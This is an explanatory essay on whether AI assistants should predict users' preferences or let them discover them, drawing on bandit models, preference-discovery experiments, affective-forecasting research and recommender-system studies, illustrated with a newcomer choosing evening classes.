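# Should AI Assistants Predict What People Will Like or Let Them Find Out for Themselves?

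## What it means to discover a preference, and what an assistant can do about it

Preference discovery is the process of learning what one likes or values by trying things and noticing how one responds. Economists and psychologists study it because people have to choose food, hobbies, jobs and cities before they know how well these will suit them. Recommender systems, which pick items for a user out of a large catalogue, and AI assistants, which can also carry out tasks, now predict what a person will like from her past behaviour and that of similar people. An assistant takes a shortcut when it uses such a prediction in place of some or all of her own trials. Whether this helps her depends largely on what she didn't know to begin with.

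Someone who has just moved to a city and wants to take an evening class may not know the options, such as the bookbinding workshop two streets away. Or she may have the full list but not know how she will respond to what is on it. She has never danced salsa, for example, and she can't tell from a timetable whether she would love it or be bored. Or there may be nothing for her to know yet, because she has no settled response to life drawing, and how she ends up feeling about it will depend on the teacher, how a friend described it to her and how many weeks she keeps going.

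A good listing cures ignorance of the options. The rest of the trouble starts after that.

### Trying things, and when to stop

Economists call something an experience good when a person has to try it to judge its worth to her. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished experience goods from search goods, such as office stationery, which a buyer can assess by looking. Most things have some qualities of each. The newcomer can look up a pottery class's price and its distance from her flat, but she has to try the class to find out whether she enjoys it.

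So she may enjoy each evening out, and she also learns something about her own taste. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) shows how the chance to learn can change a choice. A consumer called Alice prefers one of two options today if tomorrow's plans are already fixed, but prefers the other if she will face the same two options again tomorrow, because she can then use what she learns. *Predicting choice-averse and choice-loving behaviors in a field experiment with actual shoppers* (Ong, 2021) suggests that many shoppers do something like this with unfamiliar products, buying them to find out their tastes instead of trying to predict them.

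Exploration is trying options to learn about them, and exploitation is choosing what already seems best. The standard model of the tension between the two is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player faces several machines with different average payouts, pulls one lever per round, and sees only what that lever pays. Regret is how much less the player earns over all rounds than they would by always choosing the best machine.

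Suppose the newcomer has ten free Thursdays and two drop-in classes to choose from. She would get an average of 6 points of enjoyment from a night of pottery and 8 from a night of salsa, but she doesn't know this, and single nights vary. She tries each once, has a lucky 7 at pottery and a bad 5 at salsa, and sticks with pottery. Nine nights of pottery and one of salsa are worth 62 points on average, against 80 for ten nights of salsa, so her regret is 18. If she had tried each class three times and then settled on salsa, her regret would have been 6. She might still have chosen pottery after three nights of each, and then her regret would have been 14. An assistant that knew from the start that salsa suited her better could have reduced it to zero. This makes a shortcut attractive, but the calculation includes only her enjoyment on the night and leaves out anything else she might get from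 a bad one.

Real people seem to behave a bit like bandit players. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had 140 people choose among four musical styles fifty times, listen to a one-minute sample each time and rate it. Listeners choosing among familiar styles such as pop and jazz departed from their own best prediction in 44.7% of rounds, compared with 61.5% for those choosing among unfamiliar traditional music from four parts of the world. But exploring did not benefit the second group overall. The heavy explorers chose at random and sat through too much music they disliked, while the people who settled early found what they liked and then got tired of it. The textbook bandit problem leaves out that kind of fatigue, which is presumably common in evening classes too.

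People can also stop exploring too soon and never notice. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, give the example of celeriac, which one of them assumed she would dislike until she tried it and liked it. In their experiment, 646 online participants shopped for bread and made-up fruits in an imaginary shop. Participants knew what bread was worth in points, which converted to money. They saw only a rough guess of each fruit's value until they bought one unit, which revealed the true value. Over 10 or 20 rounds, they learned most of the values but not all. They sampled less over time, and their loss from not knowing the values fell and then levelled off above zero. This loss is similar to regret in the bandit problem.

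The beliefs that survived were also too pessimistic, because participants bought the fruits they were optimistic about and learned the truth, but had no reason to check their pessimistic guesses. Those with less to spend or fewer rounds to play left more fruits untried. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's later mathematical treatment, *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), concludes that choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what the person would like best.

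This is a problem for any assistant that learns from a user's history. If a woman goes to pottery every Thursday for a year, her history suggests that she prefers pottery to salsa, but she may have given up salsa after one bad night.

### Tastes people find and tastes they form

The fruits in that experiment had fixed values, and one purchase was enough to uncover them. Some real tastes work the same way. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) give the example of someone who dislikes the idea of raw fish but tries sushi and finds it delicious. On their account, the preference already existed but was hidden.

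Coffee is different because drinking it can create the preference. Many people find it unpleasant at first and come to like it as they drink more. Chapman and Gneezy describe several ways this can happen. The drinker may get used to the bitterness, associate the taste with the effect of the caffeine, or like coffee more as it becomes familiar, which is called the mere-exposure effect. Skiing falls somewhere in between. Novices are often frightened and frustrated, so a person may need a course of lessons before she can find out whether she likes it.

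A prediction means something different in each case. If the newcomer already has an undiscovered taste for salsa, then "you will like salsa" is true or false today, and an evening or two will probably show which. If she would need three months to develop the taste, the same words are a forecast about the person she would become if she kept going. "You will hate the first four weeks" could then be accurate and still be a poor reason to keep her away. A prediction that she won't like salsa can also make itself true. If she stays home because of it, she never develops the taste, and nobody sees the evidence that would have proved the assistant wrong.

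Sometimes people have no first reaction to predict. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) told 146 students that their professor would be giving a fifteen-minute poetry reading. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if someone paid them $2. Then everyone learned that the reading was free. 35% of the students who had been asked about paying wanted to attend, compared with 8% of those who had been asked about being paid. In a later version with 81 students, everyone heard a minute of the poetry first and could see that the last digit of their social security number decided which question they answered. Still, 49% of those asked about paying wanted to attend, compared with 9% of those asked about being paid.

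If one question can do that, an assistant's wording probably can too, and the assistant then partly produces the response it set out to predict. It is less clear how far this extends, because Ariely and colleagues deliberately picked an ambiguous experience and acknowledge that some experiences are plainly good or bad. Their related 2003 finding, that arbitrary numbers shifted what people would pay for ordinary goods, is disputed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that another team's supposed failure to replicate the 2003 result was entirely consistent with it. It would be rash to conclude that most tastes are as easily changed as a taste for free poetry.

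It also matters whether the newcomer wants the class itself or only what comes out of it. Chapman and Gneezy propose testing this by imagining a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. If she would press it to wake up speaking Spanish, she loses nothing she cares about by taking a faster route, but if she would rather go to the class, the faster route takes away what she wanted.

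### Four things an assistant can do

Say the assistant has some idea of what the newcomer will like. It can use that idea in roughly four ways:

- Predict and act. It picks the salsa class, pays the fee and puts the dates in her calendar.
- Predict and suggest. It shows her three classes, with a reason for each, and she chooses.
- Arrange trials. It books single sessions at four different classes over a month and asks her afterwards how each one went.
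- Leave her alone. It tells her where the classes are if she asks, and otherwise keeps out of it.

Acting for her bypasses her own discovery most completely. Suggesting options bypasses part of it, since she will probably never try whatever the list leaves out. Arranging trials also takes some prediction, because somebody has to pick the four classes, but it lets her decide which she likes. Chapman and Gneezy give the example of paying someone to try ten different forms of exercise, in the hope that they will keep doing one of them, instead of paying them to go to the gym.

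How experiences are combined matters as much as how many there are. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her. She experiences things in bundles, observes only her total enjoyment plus some random noise, and estimates what each part contributed. If the newcomer only dances salsa with one charming colleague, she can't tell whether she likes salsa or the colleague. In the model, she learns most by trying one thing at a time. A provider that can't observe her tastes can slow her learning most by continuing to serve the popular combinations she has the most experience of, and speed it up most by breaking those combinations apart.

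A provider that does know her mistakes can stop her learning altogether. Suppose she overrates pottery by two points and underrates the teacher's company by two. Her errors cancel out, so an evening with both is exactly as good as she expected, and she learns nothing and keeps buying. Della Lena and colleagues derive this as something a provider could do. An assistant's maker may or may not want to do it, but whoever arranges the trials clearly has a lot of influence over what people learn from them.

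### The argument over personalization

Castro (2026) argues for shortcuts in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*. The publisher is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that describes itself as independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan and promotes policies that favour innovation. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Several of these companies make the kind of product Castro defends.

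Castro argues that nobody has the attention to go through the tens of thousands of titles on streaming services or the hundreds of millions of products in online shops. A system that filters the options and remembers what a person wants therefore gives her more "practical autonomy", meaning more ability to get what she wants with less effort. She can always override the recommendation. Castro thinks governments should act against fraud, deception and manipulation, but not restrict memory or inference. As evidence that people value these systems, Castro cites how much they use them. By 2016, Netflix reported that recommendations drove more than 80% of viewing.

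The point about abundance seems right. The viewing figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be the same if people had stopped exploring too early. Overriding an assistant also gets harder as assistants move from suggesting to acting, a shift that Castro describes and welcomes. It is easier to ignore a list of classes than to get out of a class the assistant has already paid for.

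Gârbacea (2026) raises the opposite worry in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, although the paper favors adapting AI models to each user instead of to an average user who doesn't exist. Gârbacea warns that a system that satisfies current preferences too well may remove "the friction and challenges that prompt preference refinement" and leave people locked into what they value now. Gârbacea would still personalize, but would let users inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and have the system deliberately show them views unlike their own. The paper argues that people could become locked in but doesn't measure the risk, so its size is an open question.

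Much of this disagreement arises because Castro and Gârbacea picture different kinds of ignorance. Castro mostly has in mind a person who can't find her way through the options. An assistant that finds her the bookbinding workshop saves her an afternoon, with no obvious downside. Gârbacea has in mind a person whose tastes are still developing, and an assistant that keeps her happily supplied with pottery may keep her from getting through the four bad weeks of salsa.

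Anyone deciding what an assistant should do about a particular kind of choice can take the questions roughly in this order. How can an assistant help a person who is still learning what she likes, a problem that researchers have modelled formally, and is its prediction any better than her own guess? What do people give up and gain by trying things, how much do young workers gain by trying several jobs, and how well could an interest test or an algorithm have pointed them to the right one? Then come the possible losses, including what happens to people's autonomy when someone else finds their preferences for them, and how to advise young people who are still forming an identity. The next questions are when people do well to hand a choice over, and how high stakes or an irreversible step change the answer. The design questions are how to leave room for surprise, who bears the burden when a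 recommender system experiments on its users, and how to build tools that let people test their own tastes. Whether to predict, suggest or leave people to find out comes last, because it depends on all the other questions.

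## How an assistant can help someone who is still learning what they like

Most software that learns preferences from a person's choices assumes that she already knows what she likes and chooses accordingly, apart from occasional mistakes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its model is a two-player bandit problem in which a person is finding out what she likes, and an assistant (a robot, in the paper) tries to help her but can't see how much she enjoys anything.

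In each round, the person proposes an option based on what she has tried so far and how it went. The assistant sees her proposal and picks either that option or a different one. She then experiences the option the assistant picked. Only she feels the reward, so the assistant has to rely on what she proposed and which options she was given.

The two share one score, her regret:

R = Σₖ (m − μₖ) nₖ

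Here m is the average reward of the best option, μₖ the average reward of option k, and nₖ the number of times the assistant has picked option k. Because the formula uses averages, an unlucky night at the best class doesn't add to regret.

Take the newcomer from the previous section, and suppose that each evening is either good (1) or bad (0). She would enjoy 8 in 10 salsa nights, 6 in 10 pottery nights and 3 in 10 life drawing nights, but neither she nor the assistant knows this. She follows a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. After a good evening she asks for the same class again, and after a bad one she asks for one of the others at random. Her first four Thursdays might go like this:

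| Thursday | She asks for | The assistant books | Her evening | Added regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pottery | Pottery | Good | 0.2 |
| 2 | Pottery | Salsa | Bad | 0 |
| 3 | Life drawing | Salsa | Good | 0 |
| 4 | Salsa | Life drawing | Bad | 0.5 |

When she asks for pottery again on the second Thursday, the assistant can tell that the first evening went well. It books salsa anyway, because she hasn't tried it. On the third Thursday she asks for something other than salsa, so the salsa night must have been bad. One bad night is little evidence, so the assistant books salsa again. Her next request shows that she enjoyed it this time. The assistant then books life drawing, the only class left, and will learn from her fifth request how that went. Her regret so far is 0.7. The assistant has worked out how the first three evenings went without asking her.

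### What goes wrong if the assistant thinks she already knows

A person who knows what she likes and only slips now and then is easy to help, because the assistant can book whatever she has asked for most often. If she asks for salsa 80% of the time and for each of the other classes 10% of the time, a bound derived by Chan and colleagues puts her expected regret below about 2.1, no matter how many Thursdays go by. There is no such fixed limit for someone who is still learning. The assistant never has more information than a single player who feels every reward, and even with the best strategy, that player's regret keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

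An assistant that books whatever a person requests most often can also fail outright when she is still learning what she likes. Chan and colleagues prove this for a person who has two options, already knows the value of one, and always asks for whichever has gone best so far. Suppose she knows how much she enjoys an evening at home but is new to salsa. Her first salsa night is bad, so she asks to stay at home. The assistant counts her requests, finds home ahead and keeps her there. She gets no new experience of salsa, so she has no reason to change her request, and every further request adds to the count for home. There is some chance that this goes on forever. She might have got stuck on her own too, but an assistant should be able to fix this kind of mistake.

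The assistant can keep setting aside dates for every class, spaced further and further apart. It might book a salsa night once in the first ten weeks, again within the first hundred and again within the first thousand. On all other dates it books whatever she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of evenings spent on worse options then falls to zero, as long as she asks most often for the class with the best average so far. She doesn't have to explore, because the assistant does it for her. It also evens out any randomness in her requests.

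This guarantee is about the very long run, though. It ensures little over ten free Thursdays, and she would spend some of those in classes she didn't ask for.

### A bad learner who is easy to help

Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor way to learn on your own. With the three classes above, the newcomer would choose salsa on only about 56% of evenings. She would never improve on that, because she switches classes after every bad night, however many good ones came before it.

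With the right assistant, she can do as well as the best possible bandit player. From each request, the assistant can tell exactly how the previous evening went, so it can run any standard bandit method as if it had received the rewards itself. Someone who learns well alone may be harder to help than someone who learns badly, if her requests reveal less about her experiences.

Chan and colleagues turn this into a general limit using mutual information, which measures how much her requests reveal about which option is best. Suppose there are N options, each equally likely beforehand to be the best. For the assistant to pick wrongly at most a fraction f of the time, her requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about the best option. For 16 classes and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally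 likely. If she asks for pottery every week whatever happens, her requests carry no information, and better inference will not help. Her requests also cannot carry more information than she has learned, so the assistant has to make sure she tries enough things.

The assistant could avoid some of this by asking her how each class went. Chan and colleagues point out that a person could use her "requests" purely as a code for good and bad, and the assistant could then do just as well as if she had told it directly. A thumbs up or down after each class would give the assistant the same information and still let her ask for what she wanted, but this only works if people bother to answer.

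### How much the help was worth in simulations

Chan and colleagues then simulated people choosing among four options over 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network to assist each type of learner and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. With assistance, the win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5. The best unassisted learner, which used a near-optimal rule called the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2.

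They also compared assistants that had the right model of how the person learns with assistants that took her for someone who already knew what she liked. These are the changes in total reward compared with no help:

| Simulated learner | Assistant models her learning correctly | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
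| Epsilon-greedy: picks the best so far, with a 10% chance of a random choice | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Compared with having no assistant, the epsilon-greedy learner gained about two good evenings in 50 when the assistant's assumption was right and lost about four when it was wrong.

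The Gittins learner did slightly worse with help, even from an assistant that modelled her well. In principle, an assistant can always match a person's own performance by giving her what she asks for, and Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect training of the assistant. Real assistants will be imperfect too, so a person who already explores sensibly may gain little from help and could do worse with it.

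Simulated learners whose first five requests revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82), roughly as the theory predicts. Learners who chose more randomly were harder to help.

The assistant needed a decent idea of how the person was learning, as well as knowing that they were learning. The epsilon-greedy learner did worse with every assistant trained for a different kind of learner, by 2.20 in the worst case. The assistant trained for the epsilon-greedy learner, however, helped all the other learners except the near-optimal one. A designer who has to guess might therefore be safer assuming that people mostly repeat what has worked so far than assuming that they explore expertly. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only five simulated learners.

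### Explore, observe, exploit

In the version described so far, the person always makes a request before the assistant acts. Chan and colleagues also tested a version in which the assistant goes first in each round and either picks an option itself or lets her choose. It learns from her only when it lets her choose. Win-stay, lose-shift is somewhat less appealing here because she gets the result of every option she chooses and can't make a request just to give the assistant information.

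The assistant learned to help in stages through training, without being programmed to do so. It first explored on the person's behalf, picking the options about equally often so that she got a good idea of each. Then it let her choose and observed her choices. For the remaining rounds, it used what it had learned to pick the option it estimated to be best. When Chan and colleagues trained the assistant to expect a person who already knew her preferences, it skipped the exploring stage.

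For the newcomer, this would mean a month or so of assorted classes, then a few weeks of choosing for herself, then a standing booking. It makes sense for the classes to come first, because if the assistant watched her choose before she had tried anything, it would mostly learn her guesses about what she likes. The last stage is harder to defend outside the model, because the assistant stops letting her choose just when she has become good at choosing. By then, it could presumably let her book her own salsa nights.

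That stage looks fine in the model because of what the model leaves out. The experiments had no human participants. They used simple bandit rules in place of real human behaviour, which Chan and colleagues call a significant limitation. Each option's average reward is also fixed, so nobody acquires a taste for salsa or tires of it. The model counts only the reward and ignores any value the search itself may have. The section on what people may lose when someone else finds their preferences for them discusses whether it has any.

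### Users who reveal less, and users who dislike risk

Recommender systems often learn even less from a user than Chan's assistant does. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled a user who can only accept or reject one recommendation at a time and doesn't share her reaction. She rejects an option only when she is confident that another is better. Early on she accepts nearly everything, so an acceptance shows little more than that she thinks the option might be good. The system therefore first gets her to accept many recommendations so that she learns, then goes through the options and drops each one she rejects.

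If the system can't see her reactions, it needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations to find her best option with an error probability of at most δ, compared with log(1/δ) if it can. Cutting the chance of error from 10% to 1% would take roughly ten times as many recommendations instead of twice as many.

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, studies a system that offers two items and observes which one she takes. She can judge an item well only if she has tried similar ones, which can create a vicious circle. If the early recommendations lean towards crafts, she learns little about dance, so she turns down the salsa class that would suit her best. She learns nothing from turning it down, so she turns it down again the next time. Yao and colleagues designed a method that handles such users and tested it on synthetic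 data. Its regret grows faster the more slowly she learns, and the method fails if her estimates never settle on the truth.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) gives the assistant slightly more information. It sees what kind of result the person got, but not how much she values it. The simulated person overweights losses and small probabilities, as people do according to prospect theory, an account of choice under risk. The assistant tries to choose as she would without these distortions.

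The benefit was small, even though the assistant knew the exact form of her bias. Over 300 rounds in which the riskier of two options was better, help raised her average return from 81.98 to 84.12, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). An unbiased learner got 100.44. When the safer option was better, help lowered her return from 161.41 to 159.18, because her caution had been helping her. It is also unclear whether the assistant should correct her at all. If the newcomer minds a humiliating evening more than she enjoys a triumphant one, her caution may be part of what she likes rather than a mistake about it.

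Some of the newest theory still leaves out people who are learning what they like. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with proven guarantees for a person and an assistant who must learn to work together over many rounds. The person's preference can change between rounds, but she always knows what it is.

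### Tests with real people

The closest test with people came from Chan's Berkeley colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time, alone and with four different algorithms. When playing with an algorithm, they said which machine they wanted, saw the algorithm's suggestion, and were then free to pick any machine.

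People playing alone had an average regret of 23 (lower is better), and the best algorithm alone had 22. Together they did better than either did alone. But an algorithm that played better alone didn't always help people more. The second-best algorithm was only one point worse than the best when playing alone, yet people paired with it did six points worse than people paired with the best. Another algorithm had a regret of 36 alone, and people did about as well with it as with the second-best one.

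People immediately switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time. The suggestions seem to have worked more slowly, by changing what people chose later. Without help, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to try a machine that the best algorithm would have suggested. With help, they took fewer than two. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has no influence.

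Pandya and colleagues also sorted the players into two groups by how they explored when alone. Of the 21 people who explored widely and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the top algorithm, which explores in a similar way. Of the 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate, only 16% did, while 39% did best with a much weaker algorithm that explored more like they did. The researchers sorted the players by hand, so this result is tentative. The slot machines also showed players their points, so nobody had to work out whether they had enjoyed a pull.

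Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, used data from 12 people to model how a person learns to steer a robot arm. With 10 other people, they then tested a robot that planned around this learning. The arm drifted to one side, and the robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it. The participants steered better as a result but didn't feel that they had learned any more, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. In the team's simulations, assistance that ignored the person's learning did worse. But the robot had the right answer from the start, which was how its own arm moved, and an assistant doesn't have that kind of information about whether someone will like salsa.

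Two studies from 2026 deal more directly with taste. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) tested an assistant for people who are bored with their content feed but can't say what they want instead. The assistant tells them what they have been looking at, offers a few directions to click on, and gradually mixes in new material. In a lab study with 28 people, those using it explored an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start the conversation with a chatbot themselves. People explored more with the assistant, but this result doesn't show that they found something they went on to like.

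In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to help people who haven't yet worked out what they want to write. These people can't yet answer questions like "what kind of tone do you want?", so the model offers contrasting options while their wishes are vague and refines one as their wishes become clearer. This is similar to exploring for them and then exploiting what they have learned. In a study with 75 people, 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model when instructed to help people discover what they wanted. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

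Kim and colleagues assume that a person is already inclined towards what they end up wanting, and acknowledge that an assistant has more influence when someone forms their wishes from scratch during the conversation. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as draw out the ones they already have. This approach fits with designing tools that let people test their own tastes.

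## Is the prediction better than the person's own guess?

An assistant's prediction of how much someone will enjoy a class helps only if it is more accurate than the forecasts she can already get easily. She has her own guess, and she can usually find one person who has been to the class or an average rating from everyone who has.

To compare them, the newcomer could write down how much she expects to enjoy a salsa class, from 0 to 100, while the assistant records its own prediction without showing her. She rates the class afterwards. Suppose she guessed 40, the assistant predicted 65, a stranger who went last week rated it 80, the average rating is 70, and she rates it 75. She was off by 35 points, the assistant by 10, and the stranger and the average by 5 each. One class proves little, but the average errors across many people and classes show which forecast to trust. If the assistant is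 off by 12 points on average and the average rating by 11, then what the assistant knows about each person hasn't made its predictions any better than the average rating. The same comparison applies to predictions about careers and patients' wishes, which later sections cover.

### A stranger's report against one's own imagination

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson published two experiments in *Science* that tested whether people predict their own enjoyment more accurately by themselves or from a surrogate report, which is another person's account of how much they enjoyed the same thing.

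In the first experiment, 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight male students. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, hometown and favourite film, book and food, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and then received the other information, so all the women knew the same things before their dates. The analysis covers 25 forecasts, presumably because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier report to see.

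The women who saw only the number made errors 49% smaller than those who saw the profile. The women who read profiles enjoyed the dates more than they had expected, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, so flattering profiles don't explain the difference. Even so, 75% of the women thought the profile was the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84% would have preferred it for predicting a future one.

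In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, which a peer would supposedly use to sort them into personality type A (good), B (neutral) or C (bad). Half of them read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half saw only how one student from an earlier group of 25 had felt about being called a C. Every student was then told they were a C. Those who had seen the earlier student's reaction predicted their own feelings with errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions. When Gilbert described the experiment to 63 other students, most expected the descriptions to lead to better predictions.

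Both experiments are small, and the second favors predictions based on surrogates, because being told you have a bad personality probably feels much the same to everyone. In a project report on Grantome, a site that lists research grants, Gilbert's group says the results held up in a Korean sample.

### Why people misjudge what they will feel

People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to an event, which psychologists call the impact bias. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) gives two causes. People focus on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. They also don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened and recover, especially from something bad. If the newcomer pictures herself stumbling through salsa in front of twenty strangers, she probably doesn't think about the drink afterwards or realize that she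 will hardly care by Saturday.

Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) gives the example of someone judging how happy a blind person is, who tends to imagine going blind herself, which is very different from having been blind for years. Memory doesn't help much either, because people tend to recall unusual occasions instead of typical ones.

The bias may be smaller than some studies suggest. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and artifact* (2012) that part of it comes from how researchers ask their questions. People predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. On this view, the newcomer might be quite good at predicting what she will think of the salsa class but bad at predicting how much it will change her life.

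A surrogate report avoids these errors only if people use it, and outside a laboratory they nearly always also have a description of the experience. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) asked people to imagine living with a medical condition for a year and predict their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten kidney patients had reported an average happiness of 6.5, and the 591 respondents rated their own current happiness at 6.8. Those who saw only the patients' rating predicted 5.69. Those who read only a description of kidney disease and dialysis predicted 3.83, and those who got both predicted 4.36.

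The description removed most of the report's effect, and people discounted the report even when they had nothing else to go on. Walsh and Ayton ran the same kind of test with an invented disease, so nobody could have prior ideas about it. When they raised the reported happiness of its sufferers from 3 to 7, predictions rose by 1.9 points among people who had no description and by only 0.8 among people who had one. Reports from 1,000 patients were no more persuasive than reports from 10. None of the respondents ever had the disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that they would have felt the way the patients did.

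If an assistant says "people who took this class enjoyed it" and also shows a photo of the dance floor, the photo may lead the person to give that report less weight than they should.

### How much people have to agree

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) quotes Gilbert and colleagues on when to rely on surrogates, people who have already had the experience. Surrogates' reports predict a person's enjoyment better than imagination does when people differ little from one another and imagine events badly. Imagination predicts better when people differ a lot and imagine events well.

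Suppose people's enjoyment of a class varies around its average with a standard deviation of s points. If the newcomer adopts the average rating as her forecast, her typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is s. If she adopts one random stranger's rating, the stranger may be above or below the average, and so may she, so the mean squared error is s² + s² = 2s² and the typical error is about 1.4s. Say her own guesses have a typical error of 20 points in both of these classes:

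| Class | How much people differ (s) | Her own guess | Average rating | One stranger's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauna evening | 10 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Salsa | 25 | 20 | 25 | 35 |

Almost everyone likes the sauna about equally, so even one stranger's opinion of it is a more accurate guide to whether a person will enjoy it than her own guess. Because people disagree about salsa, she will predict her enjoyment of it more accurately if she ignores the stranger's opinion.

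A friend is a better guide than a stranger only as far as the friend shares her taste in this particular thing. If their enjoyment correlates at r (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the mean squared error falls to 2s²(1 − r). The friend's report is more accurate than the average rating only if r is above 0.5. For salsa, it is more accurate than her own guess only if r is above 0.68, and many good friends probably don't agree that closely about dancing.

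This may be why friends help less than people expect. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) found in experiments that a stranger's report was sometimes as useful as a friend's, and that a friend's advice about what the person would like was sometimes no better than knowing how someone else had felt.

Gilbert thinks people mostly like and dislike the same things. In Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy*, he points out that one person may prefer strawberry ice cream and another chocolate, but everybody prefers ice cream to gall-bladder surgery. He says reactions rarely vary widely. That seems right for the whole range of human experience, but less so for the choices people bring to an assistant. The newcomer comparing evening classes has already ruled out the options nearly everyone would dislike, so her choice depends mostly on personal taste.

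### Crowds, friends and people with similar taste

A recommender system collects surrogate reports on a large scale. The usual method, collaborative filtering, predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people who have agreed with her before, or from her own ratings of similar items.

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with people at predicting how others would rate jokes, a task where friends and spouses ought to have an advantage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes one of the experiments in a Valley News column (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of people who were visiting a Chicago museum together. Each person rated 12 jokes, saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. An algorithm made the same predictions using the ratings of 454 people, and it did better than the partners.

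In another version, with 75 pairs of people, the algorithm's margin was modest. According to *It's No Joke*, the algorithm was right 61% of the time about which jokes a person would find funnier, and the other person in the pair was right 57% of the time, although most pairs had known each other for more than five years. People were still reluctant to rely on the algorithm, partly because they thought it was easier to understand how a human makes recommendations. These experiments compare an algorithm with other people, so they don't show whether it beats the person's own guess.

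The weight to give the ratings of people with similar tastes depends on how much is known about the person. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) gives the example of Sofia, who is choosing between two superhero films. Her five friends rate *Batman* higher on average than *Fantastic Four*, by 3.2 to 2.6. But one of them, Bob, prefers *Fantastic Four*, by 2.5 to 2, and he has given the same ratings as Sofia to the three films they have both seen. Those matches could mean that Bob shares her taste, or they could be a coincidence.

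Analytis and colleagues tested which advice works better by running simulations with real ratings from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. They put people into groups of 250 and measured how often each strategy correctly predicted which of two new jokes a person would find funnier. Copying a random group member gave the right answer about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The average correlation between two people's tastes was only 0.11.

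When the simulated person had rated only a few jokes, averaging the ratings of the whole group, or of everyone with at least roughly similar taste, worked best for more than four fifths of people. Giving extra weight to the most similar people only began to help after about 15 jokes. After 75 jokes, simple averaging was best for only 10% of people. Relying on the single most similar person, as Sofia would by following Bob, almost never worked best.

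Average ratings also predict some people's taste much better than others'. Following the whole group was right more than 70% of the time for people with mainstream taste, but less than half the time for people with unusual taste. An assistant that has seen the newcomer go to two classes can't yet tell which kind of taste she has. It should probably show her the average rating and be wary of claims about "people like you".

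### People against film recommenders

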